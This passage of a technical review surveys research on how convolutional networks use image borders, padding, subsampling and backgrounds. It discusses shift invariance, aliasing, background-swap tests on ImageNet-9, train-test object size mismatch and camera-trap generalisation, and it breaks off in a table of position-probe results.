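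| 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 |

With ordinary padding, the 1 at the left end moves off the map, while the 1 at the right end stays on it. The maximum is 0 for the first row and 1 for the second, so the network can distinguish the two positions.

Kayhan and van Gemert trace this to unequal use of the pixels. As a kernel of width 2k + 1 slides along a row, it multiplies each pixel in the middle by all of its weights. With ordinary padding, it multiplies the a-th pixel from the edge by only a + k of them when a is k or less. For example, a kernel of width 5 applies three weights to the first pixel, four to the second and five to the rest. Removing the padding increases the imbalance, because the kernel then applies only one weight to the first pixel. The imbalance therefore comes from the kernel positions that the network skips, which can happen in other ways than padding with too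 few zeros.

Full convolution includes those positions by adding 2k zeros at each end instead of k. The filter then applies every weight to every pixel, and the output is k places longer at each end than the input. In the example, both rows then have a maximum of 1.

Kayhan and van Gemert tested how far from the edge a network can still tell positions apart. They shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56 × 56 pixels, placed each one in turn in two opposite corners of a black 112 × 112 canvas, and added black bars of increasing width around the canvas. ResNet-18 could still identify the corner when the bars were 128 pixels wide. No pixel of a 224-pixel input is more than 112 pixels from the edge, so the effect could extend across a whole ImageNet picture. BagNet-33, whose receptive field is only 33 pixels wide, could not identify the corner far from the edge.

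They also froze the convolutional weights and trained only the layers after them. With random weights, the networks could tell the corners apart fairly close to the edge. With weights from ordinary ImageNet training, they could do so further from the edge. So the architecture supplies a position signal before any training, and training on photographs makes that signal available further into the image.

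That experiment shows only that networks encode position. A second one tests whether they use it when they have an alternative. Kayhan and van Gemert drew black 32 × 32 images containing a red block and a green block, and the class was determined by which block was on the left. In the training images, one class was always in the upper part of the image and the other in the lower part. One test set kept this arrangement and another reversed it. A four-layer network with ordinary zero padding scored 99.8% on the first set and 8.4% on the second. Without padding, the scores were 100% and 0.2%. With full convolution, the network scored 89.7% on both. (Circular padding, which fills the frame with values from the opposite edge, also gave equal scores, but lower ones.)

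This comparison is the best evidence for the architectural view, because the images stayed the same and only the treatment of their edges changed. Networks that could easily extract height in the image relied on it almost completely, even though the order of the colours was an equally reliable cue. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the architecture had made position more available.

However, the images may make full convolution look more effective than it is. Full convolution treats a picture as if it were surrounded by zeros, and a black background probably looks much like those zeros. Full convolution makes a network use all pixels equally, but it can't hide the edge of a bright photograph, such as one of a goldfish in a tank, which still ends abruptly where the zeros start.

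The gains on photographs were smaller. Kayhan and van Gemert trained four ResNets on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on images shifted diagonally by up to 64 pixels. They measured consistency, which is how often a network gives the same answer for two shifted versions of one image. Full convolution raised ResNet-34's consistency from 87.6% to 90.1% and its average accuracy over the shifts from 82.1% to 85.7%. ResNet-101 gained about one percentage point on each measure.

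Consistency is a better measure than accuracy on shifted images, because a network that is better at recognising objects will also score higher on that. Full convolution improved ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce. With 50 images per class, ResNet-50 scored 31.1% with full convolution and 26.4% without it. With all of ImageNet, the two versions performed about equally well. Access to position therefore doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much on ordinary photographs when there are enough of them to train on. Full convolution made training ResNet-50 about 15% slower.

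### Uneven padding and blind spots

Strides can introduce an asymmetry that padding alone doesn't. Suppose a kernel of width 3 moves in steps of 2 over a row of six values with one zero added at each end. It covers the left zero and values 1–2, then values 2–4, then values 4–6. Another step would take it past the end, so it never covers the right zero. With seven values, the kernel's last position covers values 6–7 and the right zero, so both ends are treated the same.

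Alsallakh and colleagues work out that a ResNet, which halves its feature map five times, pads evenly at every halving only if the input width is one more than a multiple of 32. With the standard width of 224, the padding is uneven at all five. The downsampling layers then use padded zeros only at the top and left, and after training the average kernel in some layers is visibly lopsided.

Adding one row and one column of constant pixels to the image, to make it 225 × 225, removes the unevenness. Alsallakh and colleagues trained five networks at each size, and the larger size was slightly better every time:

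| Network | Accuracy at 224 × 224 | Accuracy at 225 × 225 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% |

The kernels also became much more symmetrical. The accuracy gains of 0.3 to 0.6 points are harder to interpret because there were no repeated runs to show how much accuracy varies by chance. The extra pixel also makes the ResNets' final map 8 × 8 instead of 7 × 7, so they average over 64 positions instead of 49.

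The consequences were more serious for the traffic-light detector that first led Alsallakh and colleagues to investigate padding. It would find a small, clearly visible light with high confidence in one frame of a driving video, then miss it in the next, when the light had moved slightly up or down. The detector scores many fixed locations in its feature maps separately, and the lines produced by padding ran through some of them. At those locations, the lines raised the score for "background" and lowered it for "traffic light". One light there scored only 7%, but the detector found it when Alsallakh and colleagues moved the whole scene up or down. They then placed a light at each location in turn, and the detector failed exactly where the lines were.

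Mirror padding, which fills the frame with values reflected from the map, largely removed the band. After the detector was retrained with this padding, its average precision rose from 49.6% to 57%. Average precision is a standard measure that combines missed lights and false alarms, and here a detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half.

A classifier with global average pooling is less exposed to this problem because it averages the features from all locations, so a weak response in one band may not matter. Alsallakh and colleagues expect ImageNet classification to suffer less from the unequal treatment of edge pixels because its objects are mostly away from the edge. That reason would not apply to a small object near the edge of a reframed picture.

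### Why subsampling breaks shift invariance

Downsampling breaks equivariance even where no edge is involved. The cause is aliasing, in which samples taken too far apart misrepresent what lies between them. (It is also why wheels sometimes seem to turn backwards in films.) Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, show exactly when it matters for a network that ends in global average pooling. Let r(x) be the response at position x if the network computed every position, and let xᵢ be the positions it keeps. If r changes slowly enough, the kept values determine all the others:

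r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) · r(xᵢ),

where B is a fixed interpolation function. Adding up both sides over all x gives

Σₓ r(x) = K · Σᵢ r(xᵢ),

where K is a constant. A shift of the image doesn't change the left side, so it can't change the right side either, and the right side is what global average pooling measures. "Slowly enough" has a precise meaning from the sampling theorem: the network must keep at least two samples per cycle of the finest wave in r. At stride 2, that rules out any wave shorter than four pixels.

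Ordinary networks don't enforce this condition. Without it, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same only for shifts by a multiple of the product of all the strides. Azulay and Weiss put that product at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so the guarantee covers one in 3,600 possible two-dimensional shifts.

The same arithmetic complicates Kayhan and van Gemert's experiment with black bars. ResNet-18's strides multiply to 32, and the two positions of the photograph were 56 pixels apart, which isn't a multiple of 32. The two classes therefore lined up differently with the sampling grid, and ResNet-18 could have used this difference as well as the border to tell the classes apart. The one-layer network with a 5 × 5 kernel didn't have this extra cue.

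Azulay and Weiss moved each of 1,000 ImageNet images by one pixel. When they shifted a crop of the kind used in training, ResNet-50's answer changed for 6% of images with PyTorch's weights and 14% with Keras's. When they shrank the image to about 100 pixels and placed it on a black background before moving it, the figures were 20% and 29%. Filling the background with colours from the image did not solve the problem. A small AlexNet-style network without subsampling, trained on CIFAR-10, was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as one with subsampling, at roughly 80%. A large network without subsampling would take far too much memory and time, because it would have to compute every position.

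The architecture does not guarantee invariance to shifts, and the training photographs determine for which images the network learns it. Azulay and Weiss found that random crops teach this invariance only for images like those in the training set. They measured how typical each test image was by its similarity to its ten closest training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical images, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. Typical images are framed the way photographers usually frame their subjects, such as a close-up of a terrier with its face in the centre.

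### Blurring before subsampling

The usual remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before sampling it, which removes waves too fine for the grid. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) adds this blur to max pooling. He splits the operation into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then skipping positions, and blurs between them.

His example is the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Ordinary max pooling over pairs turns this into 0 1 0 1, but if the row shifts by one pixel, the result is 1 1 1 1, so the mean doubles. With a blur that weights three neighbouring values 1:2:1, the two results are 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, both with a mean of 0.75.

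The next layer can undo this agreement. If it subtracts 0.8 and replaces negative values with zero, the first row becomes 0 0.2 0 0.2 and the second becomes all zeros. Azulay and Weiss use a similar example to show that blurring cannot guarantee invariance in a network with nonlinear steps, because those steps create new fine detail.

Blurring helped more on small images than on large ones. For a version of VGG trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted images, the widest blur raised consistency from 88.1% to 98.1%. When training included shifted images, blurring raised it from 96.6% to 98.8%. On ImageNet, a blur five pixels wide raised ResNet-50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3% and its accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. Each of the three blurs Zhang tried on ImageNet raised accuracy in every network, although he had expected that discarding detail might lower it.

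Azulay and Weiss then ran their own one-pixel tests on these blurred networks. The predicted class still changed for about 15% of images that they had shrunk and placed on a black background, and for up to 20% of untypical crops.

### Choosing the sampling grid

In two dimensions, downsampling with a stride of 2 can keep any of four interleaved grids of values. Ordinary networks always keep the same grid, even though a one-pixel shift moves the pattern to another. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) proposes adaptive polyphase sampling, which computes the sum of squared values on each grid and keeps the grid with the largest sum. After a shift, the same values lie on a different grid, and the rule selects that grid. Nonlinear steps don't disrupt this, because the values kept are identical, not just similar.

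This works exactly only if the shifted image contains the same values as the original. An ordinary crop doesn't meet that condition, because moving it to the right loses a strip of the scene on the left and adds a new one on the right. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that later layers amplify such differences and spread them across the map, which can destroy invariance even without downsampling. Their main experiments therefore use circular padding and circular shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. The image then effectively has no edge. Every neighbourhood of pixels in the original also occurs in the shifted version, so any remaining inconsistency has to come from subsampling.

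They also ran the test with zero padding and random crops. The consistency figures for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained without shifted images, were:

| Downsampling | Circular shifts and padding | Cropped shifts and zero padding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.88% | 90.81% |
| Blurred (5 pixels wide) | 98.19% | 95.13% |
| Adaptive | 100% | 95.12% |
| Adaptive and blurred | 100% | 96.25% |

With circular shifts, the adaptive network was perfectly consistent even before training. It was also more accurate than the ordinary network on unshifted images, at 94.0% compared with 92.0%. On ImageNet, again with circular shifts, the adaptive method raised ResNet-18's consistency from 80.4% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. The adaptive network also stayed consistent on unfamiliar images. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, its consistency remained at 100%,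 while that of a network trained on shifted images fell from 97.8% to 84.9%.

When images were shifted by cropping, adaptive sampling removed about half of ResNet-18's inconsistent answers and about a third of the smaller ResNet-20's. The remaining inconsistencies shouldn't all be attributed directly to padding. *Investigating Shift Equivalence of Convolutional Neural Networks in Industrial Defect Segmentation* (2023) explains that new values at the edge can also change which grid has the largest sum, which makes the sampling rule itself inconsistent. The study proposes trimming the edges of feature maps to limit this problem. Fixing the sampling alone doesn't make a network invariant to the shifts that a moving camera produces.

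Consistency is also not enough on its own. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) notes that a network that always outputs zeros is perfectly shift-invariant but useless. Its method learns from data which grid to keep, instead of always keeping the one with the largest values. Researchers were still looking for better solutions in March 2026, when *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* again attributed inconsistency to aliasing and strided sampling, and argued that training on shifted images does not address these architectural causes.

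### A shortcut from padding and centre cropping

Position information supplied by a network's architecture becomes a shortcut only if position correlates with the label. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case in the ISIC 2017 collection of skin photographs. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, here "lesion" or "background". The lesion is usually complete and in the centre, so pixels near the edge are almost always background. Zero padding makes those edge pixels recognisable, so a network can label anything near the padding as background without using the skin's appearance.

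To test this, Lin and colleagues trained one U-Net, a common segmentation network, on the original images and another on randomly chosen quarters of them, in which lesions often touch the edge. They then tested both networks on quarters. The first often failed to mark lesions near the edge, and its Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true areas, fell with distance from the centre. The second network's score did not drop towards the edge.

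The explanation fits the results, but Lin and colleagues changed only the training images, not the padding. They suggest padding with reflected or repeated edge values instead, but tested neither. The first network had also seen few lesions cut off by the edge, and because the researchers resized every image to 256 × 256 pixels, the quarters showed lesions at twice the usual size. A network with no position signal might have struggled with these pictures too. The experiment does establish that changing the training photographs was enough to fix the problem with the padding still in place. Lin and colleagues prefer this remedy because it breaks the link between the edge and the label, whereas another kind of padding would only make the edge harder to recognise.

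### Planted shortcuts in other architectures

If the photographs can create and remove the shortcut, they may matter more than the architecture. Suhail and Sethi (2025) offer some support for this in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*. They added a white 4 × 4 pixel patch to every training image in four collections of small pictures (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10), choosing its location according to the image's class. They trained a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into tiles and learns to combine information from them. They tested each network on images with and without the patch.

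All three networks were almost perfect with the patch and much worse without it. On all four collections, the transformer lost the most accuracy, followed by the fully connected network and then the convolutional network. A network can therefore learn a shortcut based on position without convolutions, and in this comparison the convolutional architecture offered some protection.

The ranking makes sense given how easily each architecture can access position. Fully connected networks have direct access to it, and so do standard vision transformers, which receive a code for the location of each tile. A convolutional network has to recover position from the edges of the image and from strides, unless it ends in fully connected layers. The comparison undermines the claim that padding is the main reason classifiers learn where things are, but it also shows that architecture affects how much they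 rely on a given cue, even when the images are the same.

The ranking may have other causes. Transformers usually need more training images than convolutional networks, so the objects themselves may have been harder for the transformer to learn from small collections. Suhail and Sethi also found that higher learning rates, which make larger changes to the weights at each step, increased reliance on the patch in every architecture.

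A later version of the work, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, added shortcuts based on brightness. It reports that transformers without positional encodings made almost no use of the images' real content when a shortcut was present. Such a transformer treats the patches as an unordered set, so it gets no direct information about where each patch is. The result is therefore more likely due to the brightness cue than to position.

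Neither version compares convolutional networks that differ only in their padding or downsampling. Kayhan and van Gemert's experiment with red and green blocks makes that comparison for padding, and the treatment of the edges determined the result. But position caused errors in those networks only because the training images had linked it to the class.

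## The view that using the surroundings is often correct

The third view of borders and framing is that the surroundings carry real evidence about an object, so a classifier that ignored them would make more mistakes on ordinary photographs. For example, relying on vertical position in the image did not hurt Kayhan and van Gemert's networks as long as position was correlated with the class. On this view, some apparent failures also come from the way researchers prepare the pictures.

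Probability theory makes the first part precise. Suppose a classifier has to choose between classes A and B from an object's appearance o and its background b, and that o and b are independent within each class. Then

P(A | o, b) / P(B | o, b) = [P(A) / P(B)] · [P(o | A) / P(o | B)] · [P(b | A) / P(b | B)].

Evidence from the background multiplies the odds based on an object's appearance. If pictures of airliners and ships are equally common, and a blurred grey shape is twice as common in the airliner pictures, the shape alone gives odds of 2 to 1 for an airliner. If open water is 20 times as common behind ships, the odds become 10 to 1 for a ship, and a classifier that ignored the water would be wrong about ten of every eleven such pictures. In a sharp picture, the odds based on appearance might be 10,000 to 1 for an airliner, and the water would make no practical difference.

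Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues point out in *Noise or Signal* (2020) that people use backgrounds too, and may need them when an object is blurry or distorted.

### Swapping backgrounds on ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues also built a widely used test of how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. Their collection, ImageNet-9, sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, with 450 test images in each. To separate objects from backgrounds, they used either the rectangle that annotators had drawn around the object or GrabCut, an algorithm that traces its outline. They removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. The main variants are:

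- Only-BG-T hides the object's rectangle under repeated strips of the background.
- Mixed-Same puts the object on a background from another picture of the same class.
- Mixed-Rand puts it on a background from a randomly chosen class.
- Mixed-Next always takes the background from the next class on the list.

Networks trained only on pictures without the object were right about 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. They did about as well on whole photographs. Some of the information they used may have come from framing rather than scenery, because the rectangle covering the object still shows how large it was. A network trained only on cut-out objects against a black background was right about 23% of the time on the background-only pictures.

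As with the border pixels that were enough for Carter and colleagues' networks, this shows that the information is there, not that a network uses it when the object is visible. The mixed pictures test that. These are the results for two ResNet-50s, one with standard ImageNet training and one that learned only the nine classes:

| Test images | Standard ImageNet training | Nine-class training |
|---|---|---|
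| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Same minus Mixed-Rand | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The standard network loses 19.9 points between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand, but it also loses 13.9 points on Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the class. Rough outlines, traces of the old background and odd combinations of object and scene presumably cause most of the loss on Mixed-Same. Comparing only the originals with Mixed-Rand would overstate the effect of a wrong background by a factor of more than three, so Xiao and colleagues use the difference between the two mixed sets as their measure. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) tightens the comparison by keeping only pairs in which the object has the same position and size.

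The two networks are almost equally accurate on the original photographs, yet one depends on the background more than twice as much as the other. Xiao and colleagues could not explain this. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more images of the same classes hardly changed it.

They also say that more accurate models depend less on backgrounds. More accurate networks did lose less when the background was wrong, but they were also better at classifying backgrounds alone. The odds formula would predict both results for a classifier that gets better at reading both kinds of evidence, since strong evidence from the object outweighs a misleading background. The trend is loose, though. Among five networks with standard training, the gap fell from 13.6 points for the least accurate to 6.0 for ResNet-50, but it was 7.8 for the most accurate.

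When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand, where the background is unrelated to the class, its accuracy rose by 17.3 points on Mixed-Rand pictures and by 22.3 points on Mixed-Next. But it did worse than the ordinary network on the original photographs. Training a classifier to ignore the background is therefore a poor choice if most of the pictures it will classify resemble those originals.

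Two figures in "Noise or Signal: The Role of Image Backgrounds in Object Recognition" are weaker evidence against this view than they seem. The paper reports that an ordinary network needs the background to classify about 35% of images. This counts every image that the network classified correctly in the original but incorrectly in the Mixed-Rand version, so it includes images where the new background or the cutting and pasting misled the network. The paper also reports that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background could make the network name the background's class. That is a worst case found by searching many backgrounds, and it is little evidence of how often a network would meet such a picture.

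### Newer models

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested the same idea on 40 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids. Li pasted eight kinds of object, always centred and at the same size, onto eight kinds of background. Li used half the classifiers to find the hardest pairing, the one-to-one assignment of backgrounds to objects that gave the lowest accuracy. Li then tested the other half on new photographs, excluding any classifier whose accuracy changed by more than one percentage point when Li pasted objects back onto their own backgrounds. The remaining 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy over random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one.

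So current classifiers still make mistakes when the background is wrong, and different classifiers tend to make the same ones. But two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, accounted for most of the drop. When those two objects and two backgrounds were excluded, a drop remained but was too uncertain to meet Li's criterion.

Li's comparison with plain grey gives some evidence against the claim that context helps. In the half used to choose the pairing, airplanes scored 51 points lower on buildings than on grey. They scored 4 points lower than on grey even on clouds, where airplanes are expected. No background raised accuracy for any object by more than 1.3 points, although accuracy averaged around 50% with only eight possible answers, which left plenty of room for improvement.

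The experiment may understate how much right backgrounds help. Each background was a nearly uniform patch of one material, such as grass or concrete, rather than a scene where the object would naturally appear. An object on grey also has an unusually clean outline, and grey behind an airplane may look like an overcast sky. Still, the experiment gives much stronger evidence that wrong backgrounds hurt than that right ones help.

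Ordinary accuracy still doesn't measure how much a model depends on the background. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) presents a method for training an image model on captioned pictures and compares it with other methods on ImageNet-9. The methods scored about the same on standard tests, but the new one lost the least accuracy on both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand.

### Objects look smaller in testing

Object size provides the clearest support for the argument about preparation. A random training crop usually covers less of the photograph than the test crop, so objects usually appear larger in training. With the standard settings, *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) puts the average training crop at 54% of the photograph's area, compared with 77% for the central test crop of a square photograph.

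Touvron and colleagues work out what this does to an object's apparent size. Let the photograph be a square H pixels wide, and let the object in it be r pixels wide. A training crop takes a square of width σH and resizes it to K pixels, so the object's width becomes

r_train = r · K / (σH).

In testing, the whole photograph becomes M pixels wide, and the central crop doesn't change the object's size:

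r_test = r · M / H.

Dividing the second by the first gives

r_test / r_train = σ · M / K.

For example, suppose a dog is 100 pixels wide in a photograph 500 pixels wide, with K = 224 and M = 256. A training crop with σ = 0.5 covers a quarter of the photograph and makes the dog 90 pixels wide. In testing, the dog is 51 pixels wide, which is 57% of its width in the training crop.

The training crop's share of the area, σ², varies evenly between 0.08 and 1, so σ lies between 0.28 and 1, with an average of

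(2/3) · (1 − 0.28³) / (1 − 0.28²) ≈ 0.71.

After multiplying by 256/224, objects are on average about 0.81 times as large in testing as in training. Touvron and colleagues put this ratio at roughly 0.80. At the extreme, an object in testing is a third of its training size.

The simplest correction is to enlarge the test image by 1/0.80 = 1.25. Touvron and colleagues enlarge the crop as well, so that it still shows the same part of the photograph. For a network that trained on 224-pixel crops, the calculation predicts that a test crop of about 280 pixels should work best. Their ResNet-50 results are close to that:

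| Width of test crop | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 128 | 65.4% |
| 224 | 77.0% |
| 256 | 78.0% |
| 288 | 78.4% |
| 320 | 78.3% |
| 384 | 77.7% |
| 448 | 76.6% |

The network scored 1.4 points higher with the same weights, photographs and framing, so the ordinary test had understated its ability.

A larger crop also produces a larger final feature map, which changes the distribution of the averages that the last layer receives. Touvron and colleagues corrected for this by briefly retraining the last layer and the normalisation step before the pooling. Accuracy then rose to 79.0% with a 384-pixel crop. Because 384 is well above the predicted 280, the extra detail in a larger picture probably contributed to this gain, along with the better match in size.

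In 2020, Touvron and colleagues applied the correction to EfficientNet, a newer family of convolutional networks. The improvement held on a second ImageNet test set and with cleaned-up labels, so it didn't come only from tuning to the usual test images.

In experiments that change how large an object is in the frame, enlarging the object a little can raise accuracy by bringing it closer to its size in training, and shrinking it can lower accuracy by moving it further from that size. Neither result shows whether the network relies on the surroundings.

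### The best of 324 crops

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) took the argument further in *ImageNet-Hard* by testing how many of a classifier's mistakes a different crop could fix. They resized each image to 36 sizes, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels. They then divided each resized image into a 3 × 3 grid and cut a 224-pixel square around the centre of each cell, filling any missing area with zeros. This gave 324 versions of every image.

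An image counted as solved if the classifier named the right class for at least one version. Scoring this way raised the ImageNet result of AlexNet, a 2012 network, from 56.2% to 90.0%, and that of ResNet-50 from 75.8% to 96.8%. When Taesiri and colleagues also accepted answers from a corrected set of labels, the highest result for any network trained on ImageNet was 98.9%, from a vision transformer.

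These figures are upper bounds that no one could reach in use, because picking the right crop out of 324 requires knowing the label. Making 324 different guesses among 1,000 classes would also "solve" 32.4% of the images. Taesiri and colleagues respond by showing that the 36 most useful crops are enough to bring ResNet-50 to 94.5%, while 36 guesses would solve only 3.6%. But they also used the labels to choose those 36 crops.

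Random guessing is also too weak a comparison, because a classifier's wrong answers are seldom random. With the ordinary crop, the right class is among ResNet-50's five highest-scoring classes for 92.9% of ImageNet images, according to figures listed by Touvron and colleagues. Over 324 crops, small changes in the scores will often put the right class first at least once. The upper bound may therefore show mostly that the right class already scored close to the top, not that bad framing had hidden the object.

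Taesiri and colleagues also developed a practical method that works without the label. It builds on MEMO, which adjusts a network separately for each test image until the network gives a confident, consistent answer across 16 altered copies. With random zoomed-in crops as the copies, the method raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 77.5%, a gain of 1.4 points, compared with 21 for the upper bound.

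In the zoom study, Taesiri and colleagues did find that two robustness tests are biased towards the centre of the image. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual poses against controlled backgrounds. For each anchor position, they counted the images that ResNet-50 got right at one or more sizes. The centre beat the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet, compared with 1 to 5 points on the other collections, including ImageNet. They link ObjectNet's bias to the tall, narrow pictures that smartphones take.

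Simply enlarging ImageNet-A images and cropping them to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. A network may therefore gain on ImageNet-A by learning to rely on the middle of the picture, without getting better at recognising unusual objects. However, the low starting figure makes the gain look more dramatic than it is. ImageNet-A was built from pictures that classifiers got wrong, so almost any change to the input could have corrected some of those answers.

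The zoom results are mixed evidence for the claim that surroundings are useful. Enlarging the centre removes context, and it made every ImageNet-trained network in the study more accurate. CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures from the internet, did not improve. Taesiri and colleagues say that CLIP needs some background and performs poorly on a single object in a tight crop. They don't know whether the part that processes images or text is responsible. One plausible reason is that captions often describe a whole scene, so a tight crop removes part of what the model learned to match.

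Better framing doesn't fix every error. ImageNet-Hard is a set of 10,980 images that one version of CLIP got wrong in all 324 crops. ResNet-50 scored 14.7% on it. The best model Taesiri and colleagues tested, an EfficientNet with 800-pixel inputs, scored 39.0%, compared with 88.4% on ImageNet. They estimate that about 15% of ImageNet-Hard's labels are still wrong, which lowers the scores on it somewhat.

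### Context at sites the classifier has never seen

Camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when something moves in front of them, are a hard test of the favourable view of context. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) explains that the animal may not be in the centre, in focus or at a suitable size. The background, however, barely changes between pictures from the same camera. If foxes often visit one camera and deer another, the trees and rocks at each site become good evidence about the species.

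Sara Beery and colleagues studied this in 2018 with pictures from twenty camera traps. The best algorithms of the time did very well on new pictures from the cameras used in training, but poorly on pictures from other cameras. Classifiers had more trouble there than systems that only had to find the animal.

The result is consistent with classifiers having learned the sites, but other differences between sites could also contribute to it. A new site can differ in lighting, in the animals' distance from the camera and in which species are common. The iWildCam competitions also take the precaution of keeping every picture from the test cameras out of the training set.

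In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a large model that can name more than 800,000 species, on pictures from 546 camera traps. Without site-specific training, the model exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 of them but scored only between 50% and 80% at another 162. Its accuracy varied this much even though the researchers had cropped each picture to the animal and a margin around it, which removes much of the site's scenery.

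They also found that training a model on a camera's earlier pictures can make it do worse on later ones. At 20 representative sites, BioCLIP 2 averaged 75.8% without site-specific training. After ordinary training on all the earlier pictures from a site, it averaged 53.2% on the pictures that came next. The vegetation, light, weather and animals at a site change with the seasons.

Some of that loss has causes other than backgrounds. The two most common species make up about 71% of the pictures at an average camera, which leaves few examples of the rest. At 214 of the 546 sites, training gave a worse result than no training even when Jeon and colleagues used pictures from all periods, so that nothing in the test period was new. A method designed for rare classes and small training sets raised the average at the 20 sites to 82.2%, and training the same way on all periods gave 90.4%. This difference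 of about 8 points is a better estimate of how much changes over time lower the average, though it also reflects the larger amount of training data.

### Telling useful context from a shortcut

The water behind a ship and the trees at a camera site are background that can help a classifier on its test set, but they differ in whether they stay related to the label where people intend to use the classifier. Background is useful evidence if that relation holds. Otherwise, a classifier that relies on it has learned a shortcut.

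In the odds formula, the ratio P(b | A) / P(b | B) has to stay the same. Suppose someone installs the ship and airliner classifier at a coastal airport, where water is equally common behind both. The ratio is now 1, so the odds should be 2 to 1 that the blurred grey shape is an airliner. The classifier still applies the factor of 20 that was correct for the training photographs, so it mistakenly answers "ship" with odds of 10 to 1.

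Whether a cue counts as a shortcut therefore depends on how the classifier will be used. Site backgrounds are a shortcut for a program that ecologists will install at new locations, but they may be useful for a program that stays with one camera, at least until the seasons change. The same goes for framing. A person who photographs a plant to identify it will probably center it and fill the frame, as the people who took the training pictures did, but pictures triggered by a motion sensor won't be framed this way.

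A drop in accuracy on Mixed-Rand shows that a network uses the background, but it doesn't settle whether this is a fault, because the test deliberately breaks the relation between object and background. That depends on how often objects will appear in the wrong surroundings. High accuracy on an ordinary test set doesn't settle it either, because the misleading association can hold there too, as Salaudeen and colleagues argue in work that Li summarises. A test set from the intended setting, such as pictures from cameras not used in training, does help.

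The intended setting is not always obvious, as Geirhos and colleagues' example of the cow on grass shows. A cue can also pass the test and still do harm if the network gives it too much weight. Hermann and colleagues found that networks tend to do this with cues that are easy to extract. Suppose an airliner over water is clear enough to favour "airliner" over "ship" by 50 to 1, and the water should favour "ship" by a factor of 20. The answer is still "airliner", at 2.5 to 1. A network that gives the water a factor of 200 will answer "ship", at 4 to 1.

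## Whether use of the border grows with depth

Zero padding reaches more of the feature map with every layer, so it is tempting to conclude that the border matters most in a network's deepest layers. That conclusion runs three claims together:

- Later layers encode more position information, so a probe can read it from them more easily.
- Later layers use it more, so changing it there has a larger effect on the answer.
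- Networks with many layers do either of these more than networks with few.

Fairly direct evidence supports the claim about encoding, and the best layer-by-layer figures come from VGG-16. The evidence about use is more limited, and much of it concerns backgrounds in general. Almost no studies cleanly test the claim about deeper networks.

### Reading position from a frozen network

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, built a probe for position. They took VGG-16 and ResNet-152 with their ordinary ImageNet weights, removed the final classification layers and froze the rest. For each 224-pixel image, they collected the feature maps from five successive stages of the network, resized them to 28 × 28 and stacked them. They then trained a single 3 × 3 convolution, with no padding of its own, to produce a map of location from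 the stack.

Each version of the target picture was the same for every image. In the horizontal version, the values rise steadily from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The others were a vertical version, one with a smooth bump in the centre, and two with repeating stripes. A photograph's content gives little information about any of these patterns, so the probe can succeed only if the features carry information about location. Islam and colleagues trained the probe on 10,533 photographs and tested it on photographs from another collection, on plain black and white images, and on random noise.

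Their main score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the predicted values with the order of the target values. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. If the right order of four columns is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the probe gives 1, 2, 4, 3, the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A score of 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation. For the horizontal target, the results were:

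| Test images | Probe on raw pixels | Probe on VGG-16 | Probe on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.012 | 0.742 | 0.933 |
| Black | 0.0 | 0.751 | 0.987 |
| White | 0.0 | 0.873 | 0.994 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 0.591 | 0.973 |

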